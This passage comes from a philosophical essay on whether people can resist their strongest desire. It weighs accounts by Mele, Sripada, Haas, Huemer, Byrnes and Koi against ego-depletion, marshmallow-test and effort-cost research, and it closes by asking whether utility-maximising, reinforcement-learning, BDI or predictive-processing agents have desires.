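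Mele answers that desires do not always pass on their full strength to the means of satisfying them. Sally is thinking about how good the cake will taste, not about the risk that giving herself the order will stop her eating it. When the idea of the order occurs to her, she may picture how pleased she will be tomorrow if she refuses the cake. If she acts as though the order would lower her chance of eating the cake by only 0.2, her motivation to keep quiet falls to 10 × 0.2 = 2, and she gives the order.

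Sripada objects that Sally gives the order only because she fails to think about its disadvantages for her, whereas we normally suppose that people control themselves by taking more into account. He also objects that the same mechanism would have a bizarre consequence. A man who wants to keep to his diet more than he wants cake could use willpower to break his diet, by ordering himself to eat the cake.

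Sripada also reads Mele as saying that people can control themselves only once they have begun to give in. Mele replies that this is true only of cases like Ian's. Because it takes time to start moving, a driver who is about to turn left can still stop if a dog runs into the road, and Sally can stop herself before she reaches for the cake if she says "Stop!" in time. Mele thinks that if this works, it makes her more motivated to refuse the cake than to eat it.

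Mele's account is compatible with the Humean theory. A desire and a means-end belief explain both Sally's order to herself and her reaching for the cake, so a Humean only needs to reword Strength.

### Leaving the craving out of the decision

Suppose the waiter leaves the cake on the table for twenty minutes. Sally wants it more than anything else the whole time but never starts to reach for it. Sripada thinks that people can do this and that his rivals can't explain how. His own example is Mike, who is terrified of dogs and is visiting his boss. A large Labrador paws at Mike's legs for several minutes. Mike most wants to run away, but he makes himself stay on the sofa.

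To explain such cases, Sripada divides human motivation into two systems. A deliberative system works out what would be best, all things considered, and produces desires to do it. An emotional system produces fears and cravings, often regardless of what the person judges best. Only the deliberative system can start an exercise of willpower, and only desires within that system count for or against starting one. Suppose Sally's deliberative system contains a desire of strength 7 to keep to her diet and a desire of strength 3 to avoid the effort of resisting. She resists because 7 is more than 3. Her craving has a strength of 10, but it doesn't count in this decision because it belongs to the emotional system.

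The craving can still affect what happens. If she has skipped breakfast and lunch, it may be so strong that she tries to resist and fails. If she knows from experience that she will fail, she may decide not to try.

Sripada compares willpower to a forklift. A man who wants to raise a heavy load only has to press a button, because the machine does the lifting. Similarly, Sally's desire to keep to her diet only has to start the processes that hold back her craving. The comparison shows how a fairly weak desire could have a large effect, but not why Sally would start those processes while she most wants the cake. To explain that, Sripada has to rely on his claim that the craving doesn't count.

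Sripada supports his view with evidence from exposure therapy, in which people with phobias repeatedly face what they fear. He describes Paul, who is afraid of heights and whose therapist keeps his distress at around 70 to 80 on a scale of 0 to 100 for most of each hour-long session. After a dozen sessions, Paul climbs down the fire escape of a twenty-storey building. Sripada infers that Paul's strongest desire throughout is to get away from the edge.

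Mele denies that this evidence undermines his view. The scale measures how distressed Paul is, and a desire that causes great distress may still motivate him less than a less distressing one. Paul came to therapy because he had lost his ideal job because of his fear. His desire to overcome the fear may have been stronger than the fear itself, even on the fire escape.

Other critics doubt the division itself. In the Brains Blog discussion, Zina Ward warns that such a view "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on". Scarantino argues in *Exploring the Roles of Emotions in Self-Control* that emotions can help self-control as much as they impair it. For example, a fear of diabetes might help Sally refuse the cake. If that fear directly motivates her to use willpower, Sripada is wrong that only the deliberative system's desires count.

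If Sripada is right, the Humean theory can be kept in an amended form. Desires still motivate every action, including the exercise of willpower, but we don't always act on the strongest one. Whether reasoning can create desires without the help of earlier ones is a separate question. Sripada allows that deliberation may weigh how desirable different outcomes are, which fits the Humean theory, or that it may weigh moral and other reasons, which might not.

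### Does "strongest" just mean "the one she acts on"?

If "the strongest desire" just meant the one a person acts on, Strength would be true by definition. That would remove the puzzle, but it would also leave Sally's refusal unexplained, because saying that her desire to keep to her diet was stronger would only repeat that she refused the cake.

Sripada thinks "strongest" means more than this. A desire disposes someone to act, and dispositions come in degrees. One vase can be more fragile than another even if it is wrapped so well that it never breaks. Similarly, one desire can be stronger than another even if something prevents the person from acting on it. Sripada borrows an analogy from the philosopher Randolph Clarke, in which two jets of air blow on a ping-pong ball from opposite sides of a table. The ball would normally move away from the stronger jet, but if the table slopes steeply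 enough towards that jet, the ball will roll towards it.

He also imagines that Sally resists on Monday but fails on Tuesday, because someone has given her a pill that weakens her ability to suppress cravings. Her desires are exactly as strong on both days, and she tries equally hard. If her strongest desire were by definition the one she acts on, her desire to keep to her diet would have been weaker on Tuesday. This seems wrong, so the strength of a desire can't be just a matter of whether she acts on it. But a Humean can accept all this and say that on both days Sally was most motivated to try to resist, and that on Tuesday she lacked the ability to succeed. The case therefore doesn't show that a weaker desire can ever make someone try to resist.

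Attention, pleasure and willingness to pay can all indicate how strong a desire is before Sally acts on it, but they might give different rankings. The cake might hold her attention more than anything else in the room, though she would pay much more to be sure of keeping to her diet. The simplest Humean solution relies on such differences. On this view, people often resist the desire that feels strongest, which makes Resistance seem obvious, but they never resist the one that motivates them most. Sripada needs a case in which someone resists a craving that is stronger than the competing desire on every reasonable measure of motivation, and neither Mike nor Paul is clearly such a case.

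### Haas on the limits of everyday psychology

In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, the philosopher Julia Haas argues that philosophers can't settle this dispute with their current approach. They try to give consistent accounts that fit everyday experience of beliefs and desires, but several incompatible accounts do this about equally well. She thinks philosophers should also test their accounts against the sciences of decision-making. Sally's case supports her complaint, since whether people think Sally could sit in front of the cake for twenty minutes while her strongest desire is to eat it seems to depend on which theory they already favour.

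According to Haas, the evidence points to at least three systems that evaluate options. A hardwired system makes people approach rewards and avoid threats automatically. A habitual system stores how well actions have turned out in the past, and a deliberative system works through the likely consequences of each option. To distinguish habit from deliberation, experimenters may overfeed an animal with a food it has learned to work for. If it keeps working for that food afterward, it is probably acting from habit.

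These systems can favour different options. In the model Haas adopts, each system estimates how accurate its predictions are for the problem at hand, and the one with the highest estimate takes control. If Sally has ordered dessert on every previous visit, her habitual system may take control, and she will eat the cake. In an unfamiliar restaurant, her deliberative system is more likely to take control, and she may refuse. In both cases she does what the system in control values most, and no other system is left to override it. Haas therefore rejects Resistance. She adds that people can still control very strong desires, especially if they understand how their minds select between these systems.

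The argument depends on when one measures strength. Suppose Sally's habitual system assigns a value of 12 to eating the cake and her deliberative system assigns a value of 8 to refusing it, but the deliberative system is estimated to be more accurate, so Sally refuses. Haas can deny that Sally has gone against her strongest desire only by measuring strength after the habitual system has dropped out. Before that, her desire to eat the cake was stronger, and she didn't act on it. But Sally did nothing to overcome that desire, so this is closer to Kennett and Smith's view than to Sripada's.

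Haas would also change the Humean theory more than Sripada does. She replaces the everyday notion of desire with reward and value, as scientists who study learning define them. The habitual system doesn't represent what an action will lead to, so someone who acts from habit may not need a means-end belief. A Humean would have to stop requiring such a belief in these cases or deny that the person acts for a reason.

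### Is willpower driven by a judgement or by another desire?

In *Moral Motivation*, Huemer distinguishes appetites and emotions from prudence, the motive to promote one's long-term interests, and from the motive to do what one judges good or right. Sally wants the cake but judges that it is bad for her. Huemer thinks the puzzle is mistaken in treating her appetite and her judgement as if they shared a scale of strength. On his view, there is no "strongest desire" when the two conflict, and nothing implies that Sally must eat the cake. He adds that this explains why it would be weak of her to give in, since her judgement has already taken her desire for the cake into account.

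If Huemer is right, the Humean theory fails, because a judgement can move Sally without a desire. But she is more likely to give in to her appetite if she has skipped two meals, just as people are more likely to break a promise when keeping it would mean giving up a lot. Huemer could accept that stronger appetites are harder to resist, but then he is already comparing how strongly appetites and judgements move people.

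Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence, explains willpower without giving judgement a separate power to motivate. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, last revised in July 2026, he says that thoughts can be attractive or unattractive, and that people keep the attractive ones in mind and start planning how to make them come true. Sally finds the taste of the cake attractive, but she also finds the thought of herself keeping to her diet attractive and the thought of herself breaking it unattractive. For Byrnes, Sally uses willpower when she holds the thought of herself keeping to the diet so firmly in mind that the thought of the cake can't push it out.

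This explains why people rarely use willpower to give in to temptation, without dividing the mind as Sripada does. To manage her own attention so that she would eat the cake, Sally would have to think about herself breaking her diet, and that thought would put her off.

Byrnes suggests that people also have an innate drive to avoid controlling their attention, because stray thoughts are often useful. Suppose keeping her diet in mind has an attraction of 5 for Sally, and the effort subtracts 3. She keeps thinking about the diet. If she is tired and the effort subtracts 6, she lets the thought go, and the cake comes back to mind. Byrnes admits that nobody has yet done the experiment that would show whether the brain produces the signal this drive requires.

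Byrnes's account is almost entirely consistent with the Humean theory, since what Sally finds attractive drives her willpower as well as her craving. It also suggests how she can begin to resist. Her thoughts alternate between the cake and her diet, and she may start to control her attention at a moment when she is thinking of her diet and finds it more attractive. The craving might be her strongest desire for most of the evening but not at that moment.

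### Holding out without knowing what is best

Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, argues that people exercise self-control when they bring their behaviour into line with an intention despite a competing motive, whether or not they have ranked the options. Most philosophers assume instead that self-control serves the option a person ranks higher. Joanna, for example, is angry that her husband has invited his racist cousin for the holidays. She thinks that he deserves to be yelled at and that it would be bad to hurt him, and she can't decide which matters more. She makes an effort not to yell, and remains unsure whether she was right.

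Sally could be in the same position. She may want to be healthier but suspect that she is dieting only because of oppressive ideas about beauty, and she may have no settled view about whether to continue. If she still decides to refuse dessert tonight and sticks to that decision with difficulty, we would naturally say that she has controlled herself. Koi thinks this is harder than ordinary self-control, because Sally can't strengthen her resolve by reminding herself that refusing is best. Conditions such as depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder can make it harder both to rank options and to stick to a decision, so such struggles may be common for some people.

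People may even use self-control against their better judgement. Koi discusses Mele's example of Bruce, a boy who joins his friends in a burglary that he thinks is wrong and has to master his fear to go through with it. The example makes it less bizarre that someone might order himself to eat a cake, which weakens one of Sripada's objections to Mele. One could reply that Bruce's self-control does fit his ranking of values, for example because he values showing courage. But Koi points out that with enough imagination we can redescribe any case in this way. We could equally say that a dieter who refuses cake really values its flavour more than her diet, and so is acting against her better judgement.

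Koi doesn't specify the mechanism people use to control themselves, so the account neither supports nor refutes the Humean theory. Koi gives intentions a central role and follows Bratman in treating an intention as a commitment to a plan. The Humean theory can accommodate this role if Sinhababu is right that intentions consist of desires and beliefs, but it fails if an intention can move Sally when no desire supports it.

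A Humean might insist that Sally must have wanted to refuse more than she wanted to eat, since she refused. Koi considers a similar argument from economics, that people's choices reveal their preferences. Koi replies that if every choice reveals a ranking of preferences, such a ranking can't be what distinguishes self-control from other behaviour.

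## What have experiments shown about mental effort?

Two lines of research once seemed to show that willpower is separate from what people want. In one, psychologists measured how long young children could wait for a bigger treat. In the other, they found that people did worse on a task requiring self-control if they had just done another such task, as we would expect if willpower tires like a muscle. Holton relied on this second finding. Later studies have weakened the evidence from both lines of research. A popular alternative is that people exert self-control when it seems worth the effort.

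### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the "marshmallow test", associated with the psychologist Walter Mischel, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and have two. *Inhibitory Dimensions and Delay of Gratification* describes a later version. The child chooses a treat from a box, and the experimenter puts two treats on one plate and ten on another, then says she has to leave the room to do some work. If the child eats nothing and waits until she returns, he gets the ten treats. If he can't wait, he can ring a bell to bring her back, but he then gets only two.

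According to *Your wish is my command!*, pre-school children who find it hard to wait tend to do worse at school later and have higher rates of substance abuse and criminal offences. One explanation is that waiting draws on a general ability that varies between children. But *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Barragan-Jason, Atance and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger 2018 study by Watts and others that found weaker correlations. These disappeared once the researchers controlled for demographic characteristics and the children's early social environment. The same advantages at home may help children both to wait and to do well later.

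Waiting also depends on whether the child expects the second treat to arrive. In an experiment reported in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, three- and four-year-olds could wait up to 15 minutes for a second marshmallow. Children in the baseline group waited 734 seconds on average, while two groups that had first experienced broken commitments waited 535 and 394 seconds.

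The broken commitments probably made the children less confident that waiting would pay off. Broken commitments don't make marshmallows less attractive, and they are unlikely to have exhausted the children's willpower. A Humean would expect this loss of confidence to weaken the children's motivation to wait. If a child's desire for the second marshmallow has a strength of 10, and his estimate of how much waiting raises his chance of getting it falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the force towards waiting falls from 9 to 5 on Sinhababu's rule. Someone who believes in a faculty of willpower can accept this too, since even a strong-willed child has no reason to wait for a treat that isn't coming. But it means that waiting time is not a pure measure of willpower.

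### Does self-control run down with use?

The psychologists Roy Baumeister, Mark Muraven and other colleagues introduced the theory of ego depletion in 1998. According to this theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so exerting self-control on one task leaves less of that resource for the next.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested the theory with tasks often used in earlier experiments. In one version, participants spend seven minutes crossing out every letter "e" on a page of text. On a second page, half of them carry on as before. For the others, whether to cross out an "e" now depends on whether there is a vowel before or after it, so they have to override the habit they have just formed.

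Everyone then tries to trace three figures without lifting the pen or going over any line twice. Two of the figures are impossible to trace this way, but the participants don't know that. They can ring a bell to stop at any time, and the experimenter records how long they keep trying, up to 20 minutes. If overriding the habit has used up some of their self-control, they should give up sooner.

For years, the evidence for such effects looked strong. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a meta-analysis, led by Martin Hagger, that combined 198 tests from 83 studies. The average effect was d = 0.62, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, roughly 73% of the control group would do better than the average person in the depleted group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

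Small studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect, which can make the effect look larger than it is. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, acknowledge that another team's estimate was close to zero after correcting for this kind of bias.

Hagger then led an attempt to replicate the effect in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reported an effect size of only 0.04. In a commentary with the same title, Dang (2016) objected that the first task had complicated rules but did not let people form a habit that they then had to override. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs also objected to the procedure. In a reply quoted in Discover Magazine's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, they promised to run their own replication with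 tasks that actually required self-control.

Vohs's replication is harder for the theory's supporters to dismiss, because experts on depletion proposed the tasks and the participating laboratories judged how well each would work. The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found an effect size of 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30. People gave up on the figures after about 16 minutes on average, and those who had overridden their habit gave up only 27 seconds sooner.

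The researchers had excluded 30% of participants under rules they set in advance. When they included everyone, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but still very small.

Sixteen of the laboratories used a different pair of tasks. Participants wrote about a recent trip, and half of them had to avoid any word containing the letters "a" or "n". They then answered questions such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon. Avoiding the letters made the writing seem far more difficult and effortful (d = 3.09), while the new rules for crossing out letters made a much smaller difference (d = 0.46). If effort used up a resource, we would expect the writing to have the larger effect on the next task, but its effect was 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the crossing-out. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the second tasks also differed and one may have been a more sensitive measure.

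These results remove much of the support that Holton hoped to get from depletion experiments. There could still be a faculty of willpower, since a faculty need not tire after a few minutes' use. In *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue that Vohs's replication does not settle whether depletion exists.

The best recent evidence for depletion comes from much longer tasks. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task in which they had to look away from something that suddenly appeared. Participants then had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples with 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied between samples. This is about half the original estimate, but too consistent to dismiss as chance.

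People therefore do seem to get worse at self-control after half an hour or more of hard mental work, but they may be either less able to control themselves or less willing to make the effort. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a first-person defence of the theory, accepts that people save their remaining energy rather than run out of it. It compares this to tired muscles, which can do more if someone offers enough money, as in Holton's handgrip example. A Humean can again explain this by an aversion to further effort.

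However, we can't assume that tired people care less about doing well. Vohs and colleagues asked participants how motivated they had been on the second task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.25 in the depletion group and 5.14 in the other group. But performance hardly fell in that study, so there was little decline for a loss of motivation to explain. The result doesn't establish that motivation stays the same after 40 minutes.

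### Dieters in a brain scanner

Other researchers treat self-control as a choice between options with different values. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned the brains of dieters while they decided what to eat. The dieters rated 50 foods separately for taste and health. For each dieter, the researchers picked a food that the dieter had rated as neutral on both. The dieter then chose between this food and each of the others, on a scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". At the end, the researchers picked one of these choices at random and carried it out.

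The researchers classed 19 dieters as self-controllers because they turned down most foods they liked but thought unhealthy. Another 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, rose with how much the person wanted to eat the food on offer. This activity reflected both health and taste in the self-controllers, but only taste in the other group.

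A second region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active when people resisted a tempting food than when they gave in. But its activity did not vary with how healthy the food was, so it did not seem to hold a competing estimate of the food's value. Hare and colleagues concluded that this region helps long-term concerns such as health influence a single value signal. This conclusion fits poorly with theories in which a patient system and an impulsive one each assign values and compete for control, and it does not support Sripada's account of a divided mind.

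In *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands. They again found a value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that reflected health ratings in the self-controllers but not in the others. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only 15 participants counted as self-controllers, even under a looser definition than the original, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

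The evidence was weaker for the dorsolateral region, whose average activity was no higher when people resisted than when they failed to. Scholz and colleagues could reproduce the original result by choosing the most responsive point within the region for each person. But the same method produced a similar result in white matter, the brain's wiring, which should not distinguish between successful and failed self-control. There is therefore little evidence for identifying this region with Holton's faculty of willpower.

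The replication also has a result that supports the Humean view. The two groups agreed almost perfectly about which foods were healthy, with a correlation of 0.989 between their average health ratings of each food. Believing that a chocolate bar is unhealthy wasn't enough to make people refuse it. The self-controllers seem to have cared more about health, or at least given it more weight at the time.

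An opponent such as Huemer could reply that this is the wrong kind of belief. He thinks the judgement that one *ought* to eat healthily can motivate people, and the two groups may have differed in how firmly they made this judgement. The scans can't show whether this explains the difference between the groups, because the value signal reflects how much someone wants a food overall, whatever made them want it.

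### Effort as the cost of missing something else

In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) offer an explanation for why choosing the better option can feel like a struggle, even if a single process compares the options' value. The mental processes that people use for difficult tasks can handle only a few things at once, so using them for one task means giving up their next-best use, which economists call an opportunity cost. On this model, the feeling of effort is how people experience that cost, and it motivates them to switch to something else.

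People can daydream at any time, so they almost always have something else to do. According to *Feeling the force*, the model predicts that a difficult memory task will feel more effortful than an easy one because it leaves less room for daydreaming. It also predicts that people will tire of a task with a fixed reward, because the balance between cost and reward worsens as they continue. This could explain why Dang and colleagues found an effect after 40 minutes, without assuming that anything had run out.

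The model also explains how a calm desire can be strong and yet require effort to act on. For the student who stays at home to revise while her friends are at a party, revising might have a value of 10, and the best alternative use of her attention, chatting to her friends on her phone, a value of 8. She keeps revising because 10 is more than 8, but it feels like hard work because she is giving up so much. If the best alternative had a value of only 2, she could revise with the same strength of desire and hardly notice any effort. The effort comes from what she is missing, so it doesn't show that her desire for a good mark is weak or that something other than desire is keeping her at her desk.

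Researchers can measure how much people dislike mental effort by seeing how much money they would give up to avoid it. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, had people choose between amounts of money for tasks of different difficulty. For example, if someone is equally happy with $2 for a hard task and $1.40 for an easy one, the extra effort costs her 60 cents. They found that this cost varies with how demanding the task is, the person's age, and how much the person generally engages in thinking. People therefore treat effort like other things they dislike, and will put up with it for a large enough reward.

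The *feeling* of effort is less clearly a measure of this cost. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports an experiment in which people rated their effort and discomfort while doing a memory task. Their effort ratings tended to fall as the task went on, while their discomfort ratings rose. Discomfort predicted whether they would be willing to do the task again, but effort did not. If effort were the felt cost of continuing, we would expect it to predict this too. Kurzban and colleagues may have described discomfort rather than effort.

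*When do we experience effort?* (2026) rejects all accounts that equate the feeling of effort with a signal of costs, though it grants them the advantage of covering both physical and mental effort. On these accounts, a woman who carries a painfully hot dish to the table and a student who ignores her phone both feel the cost of continuing.

### Deciding how hard to try

The theory of the expected value of control adds an account of how people decide how much effort to make. A "control signal" specifies what to control, such as keeping one's attention on a book, and how strongly. The expected value of a signal is its expected payoff minus its cost:

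EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ [Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ)] − Cost(signal)

Here "state" covers the person's circumstances and condition, including the task's difficulty, and Pr is the probability of each outcome. The cost rises with the strength of the signal. According to the theory, the brain compares the available signals and selects the one with the highest expected value.

Suppose the student is trying to learn a chapter while her brother watches television beside her and, for simplicity, that failing to learn it has a value of 0. The table compares three levels of effort when learning the chapter is worth 20 to her and when it is worth 40 because the test is more important.

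| Effort | Chance of learning the chapter | Cost | Expected value if learning it is worth 20 | Expected value if learning it is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| High | 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 22 |

She makes a moderate effort on the less important test, because the benefit of trying harder wouldn't justify the extra effort, and a high effort on the more important one. She tries hardest when she most wants to succeed. If effort were a sign that desire was missing, we would expect the opposite.

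The calculation is very close to Sinhababu's rule. Moderate effort raises her chance of success on the less important test by 0.5, so the force towards making that effort is 20 × 0.5 = 10. Subtracting 4 for the effort itself leaves 6, the difference between the expected values of moderate effort and no effort. In effect, the theory adds an aversion to effort to the desires Humeans already recognise.

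Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, varied how much people could earn and how far earning it depended on their performance rather than on factors beyond their control. People exerted more cognitive control when the reward was larger and when their performance made more difference to whether they got it. A Humean would predict both results, since the reward appeals to a desire, and changing how much performance matters changes a means-end belief.

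People also seem to exert control differently depending on whether they face a reward or a penalty. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) reports that people tend to respond faster when good performance earns a reward, and more slowly and accurately when bad performance brings a penalty. It explains that they weigh costs and benefits the same way in both cases but arrive at different strategies. This resembles Sinhababu's distinction between positive desires and aversions, though he distinguishes them by how they feel rather than by how fast people respond.

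Some more detailed claims about control are less certain. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) questions the evidence for one proposed mechanism by which people control their decision-making, but accepts that there is good reason to think they control it in other ways.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that control results from a decision based on reward, so the theory doesn't need a little person in the head who decides when to use willpower. This offers an answer to Holton, who suspects that the smoker in his example must be doing more than letting her desires settle the matter. The answer is that she does make an effort, but what she wants and expects determines how much.

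The theory doesn't prove that the Humean is right. It takes the values of outcomes as given, and an anti-Humean could say that a judgement about what is good sets some of them. But the theory conflicts with Holton's account of cases like the divorced man who no longer has any desire to refuse cake. According to the theory, he should make no effort to resist, because resisting has no expected benefit for him and effort is itself a drawback. The experiments don't test this, because the participants had some reason to do well, such as money or a wish to cooperate with the experimenter.

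### What is left of a separate faculty?

The strongest remaining evidence for a faculty of willpower is the effect that Dang and colleagues found after long tasks. Either a cost-benefit theory or a real loss of ability can explain this effect. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines the two explanations. In this model, energy, attractive alternatives and limited processing capacity all limit how much effort people make, and the parts of the brain that carry out effortful control also gradually weaken with use. If this is right, Holton's comparison of willpower to a muscle was partly correct.

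Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by offering people a large bonus after 40 minutes of demanding work. If their performance fully recovered, they had probably been unwilling to make the effort. If it stayed low even though they were plainly trying, they had probably lost some ability. Neither result would refute the Humean theory, because something that tires, like a runner's legs, need not be a motive.

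## Can a machine be built that acts without desires?

Humeans agree that people never act without a desire, but disagree about whether anything else could. Sinhababu defends the Humean theory only as a truth about human beings and thinks it is not a necessary truth. Other Humeans regard it as a conceptual truth, so that having desires is part of being an agent.

Smith (2013) accepts what he calls the standard story of action, inherited from Hume. On this story, a bodily movement is an action because two psychological states produce it in the right kind of way. One of them is a final desire, a desire for something for its own sake. If this story is right, a machine without desires could move but not act.

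In his dissertation, Sinhababu grants that we can imagine creatures whose motivation follows different laws. He discusses Christine Korsgaard's view that the Humean theory roughly describes animals, but that people can create new motives in ways the theory rules out. Sinhababu thinks people can't do this either, but he allows that beings with different brains might reason in ways people cannot, just as people can reason in ways animals cannot.

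Sinhababu's theory is about humans, so a machine that acted on belief alone would not refute it. Smith would deny that the machine was acting, but this would be hard to accept if it made plans and revised them when it learned something new, without any state that played the part of a desire. So it is worth looking at how engineers and theorists design agents, and at what plays that part in each design.

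### Probabilities and utilities

The easiest design to classify is an expected-utility maximiser. It considers the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies the probability of each outcome by a number for how desirable it is, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the system does a, and U(s) is the utility of that outcome. The system takes the action with the highest total.

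Suppose a delivery robot assigns a utility of 10 to delivering a parcel on time, 4 to delivering it late and −20 to losing it. It can take the main road or a canal path, where it might fall into the water.

| Route | On time | Late | Lost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 7 + 1.2 = 8.2 |
| Canal path | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 9 − 2 = 7 |

The robot takes the main road. If a traffic report lowers its chance of being on time by that route to 0.2, the expected utility of the main road falls to 2 + 3.2 = 5.2, and the robot takes the canal path instead. If the parcel contains only leaflets and the designers change the utility of losing it from −20 to 0, the canal path is worth 9 and the robot takes it, even with the original probabilities. The probabilities therefore function as beliefs and the utilities as desires.

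In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum quote the philosopher David Lewis on the independence of desires from beliefs: "Any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief. An expected-utility maximiser is about as Humean as a machine could be, at least if being disposed to act is enough for having a desire.

### Reward and what a trained agent learns to pursue

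Designers often can't write down suitable utilities, so they let a machine learn by trial and error. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a method in which the machine receives rewards for good moves and penalties for bad ones, and learns to earn as much reward as it can. A reward is just a number that the training set-up supplies. Many such machines also keep value estimates, which predict how much reward will follow from an action. The machine's policy is its rule for what to do in each situation.

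One common method, Q-learning, updates the estimated value Q of taking action a in situation s like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next situation. γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and α sets how much each prediction error changes the estimate.

Suppose a cleaning robot reaches a junction. Turning left takes it to a dusty room, where it earns a reward of 10 and the exercise ends, so no later rewards count. If its estimate for turning left starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the estimate rises to 5 after one try, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three. If its estimate for turning right is 6, the robot will favour turning left after trying it twice.

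The estimate resembles a belief because it is meant to match the rewards the robot receives, and the robot corrects it when it doesn't. But it also determines which way the robot turns, as a desire would. Junker and colleagues say that reinforcement learning represents probabilities and values separately. This is true of machines that keep a model of where each action leads, but less clearly true of a robot that stores only Q-values and has no separate record of where the dust is. If its designers stop rewarding it for collecting dust, it will keep turning left until enough unrewarded trips have lowered the estimate, much as the overfed animal keeps working for food out of habit.

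A Humean can say that the estimate is a belief about reward and that the robot also wants reward. But the robot need not represent reward at all. The training process uses reward to adjust the robot's settings. After training, engineers can turn off both the rewards and the learning, and the robot will still turn left. Its past rewards explain why it behaves this way, much as natural selection explains why people like sugar. It doesn't follow that the robot wants reward, any more than people who eat cake are trying to have more descendants.

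We also can't tell from the rewards what else the robot might want. If the dusty room was also the only one with a light on during training, the robot may have learned to head for dust, for light or to the left. All three would have earned the same reward, and they would lead to different behaviour only in a new building, such as one where the lights are on in the clean rooms. Even on Schroeder's theory, which explains desire by reward learning, organisms want the things they represent as rewarding, and these need not include reward itself.

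### A program with a list of desires

Belief-desire-intention software seems to simplify the question by storing desires explicitly. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a program with separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. On each cycle, the program reads a queue of recent events, generates options, chooses some and adds them to its intentions. It then carries out any action that is due, takes in new events, and drops whatever it has achieved or found impossible.

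Rao and Georgeff's main example is an air traffic management system that was being tested at Sydney airport. Its beliefs are its information about things like the wind and aircraft positions. Its desires are its objectives, which can conflict. For example, it might have the objectives of landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and making the most of the runway, even if it can't achieve all three.

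The program needs intentions because the world changes while it is calculating. It might never finish in time if it recalculated the best landing order after every gust of wind, but if it never reconsidered, it might stick to an order that had become impossible. The part of the system that decides the order therefore keeps to it until all the aircraft have landed or the next one can no longer arrive on time. This follows Bratman's view that an intention settles a question so that the agent can stop weighing it.

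The entries in a data structure called "desires" are similar to desires because they determine which plans the program adopts. The name doesn't show that the structure contains desires, since the aircraft would land in the same order if a programmer renamed it "targets".

The software can also be programmed to violate both of Sinhababu's theses. Agiollo and Omicini describe a step in which the program generates desires from its current beliefs and intentions. A programmer could include a rule that adds a desire to divert the next aircraft whenever the program believes there is fog. The rule would work even if the program stored no underlying desire for safe landings, which a Humean might say the rule serves. If following the rule counts as reasoning, the program has reasoned to a new desire without using any desire as a premise.

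A programmer could also make the program carry out an intention after deleting the desire that led to it. The program would then be like the divorced man who refuses cake because of an old resolution that no desire supports any longer. People can act this way on Holton's account but not on Sinhababu's. The program shows that the idea is coherent, but not that any person has ever acted this way.

There has been little research on where the desires come from. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 works that add machine learning to agents of this kind or similar ones. Of these works, 81 dealt with belief representation, planning or both. None used machine learning to generate options (possible goals) from the agent's beliefs and intentions.

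### Agents that act to make their predictions true

The designs discussed so far all rank outcomes or actions. Predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works, may offer a way to build an agent without such a ranking. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error in its predictions, either by changing a prediction or by acting to make it come true. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes then move the arm until those sensations arrive. Researchers have built simulated agents on the same principle, an approach known as active inference. If predictions can explain all of an agent's behaviour, the agent seems to need no desires.

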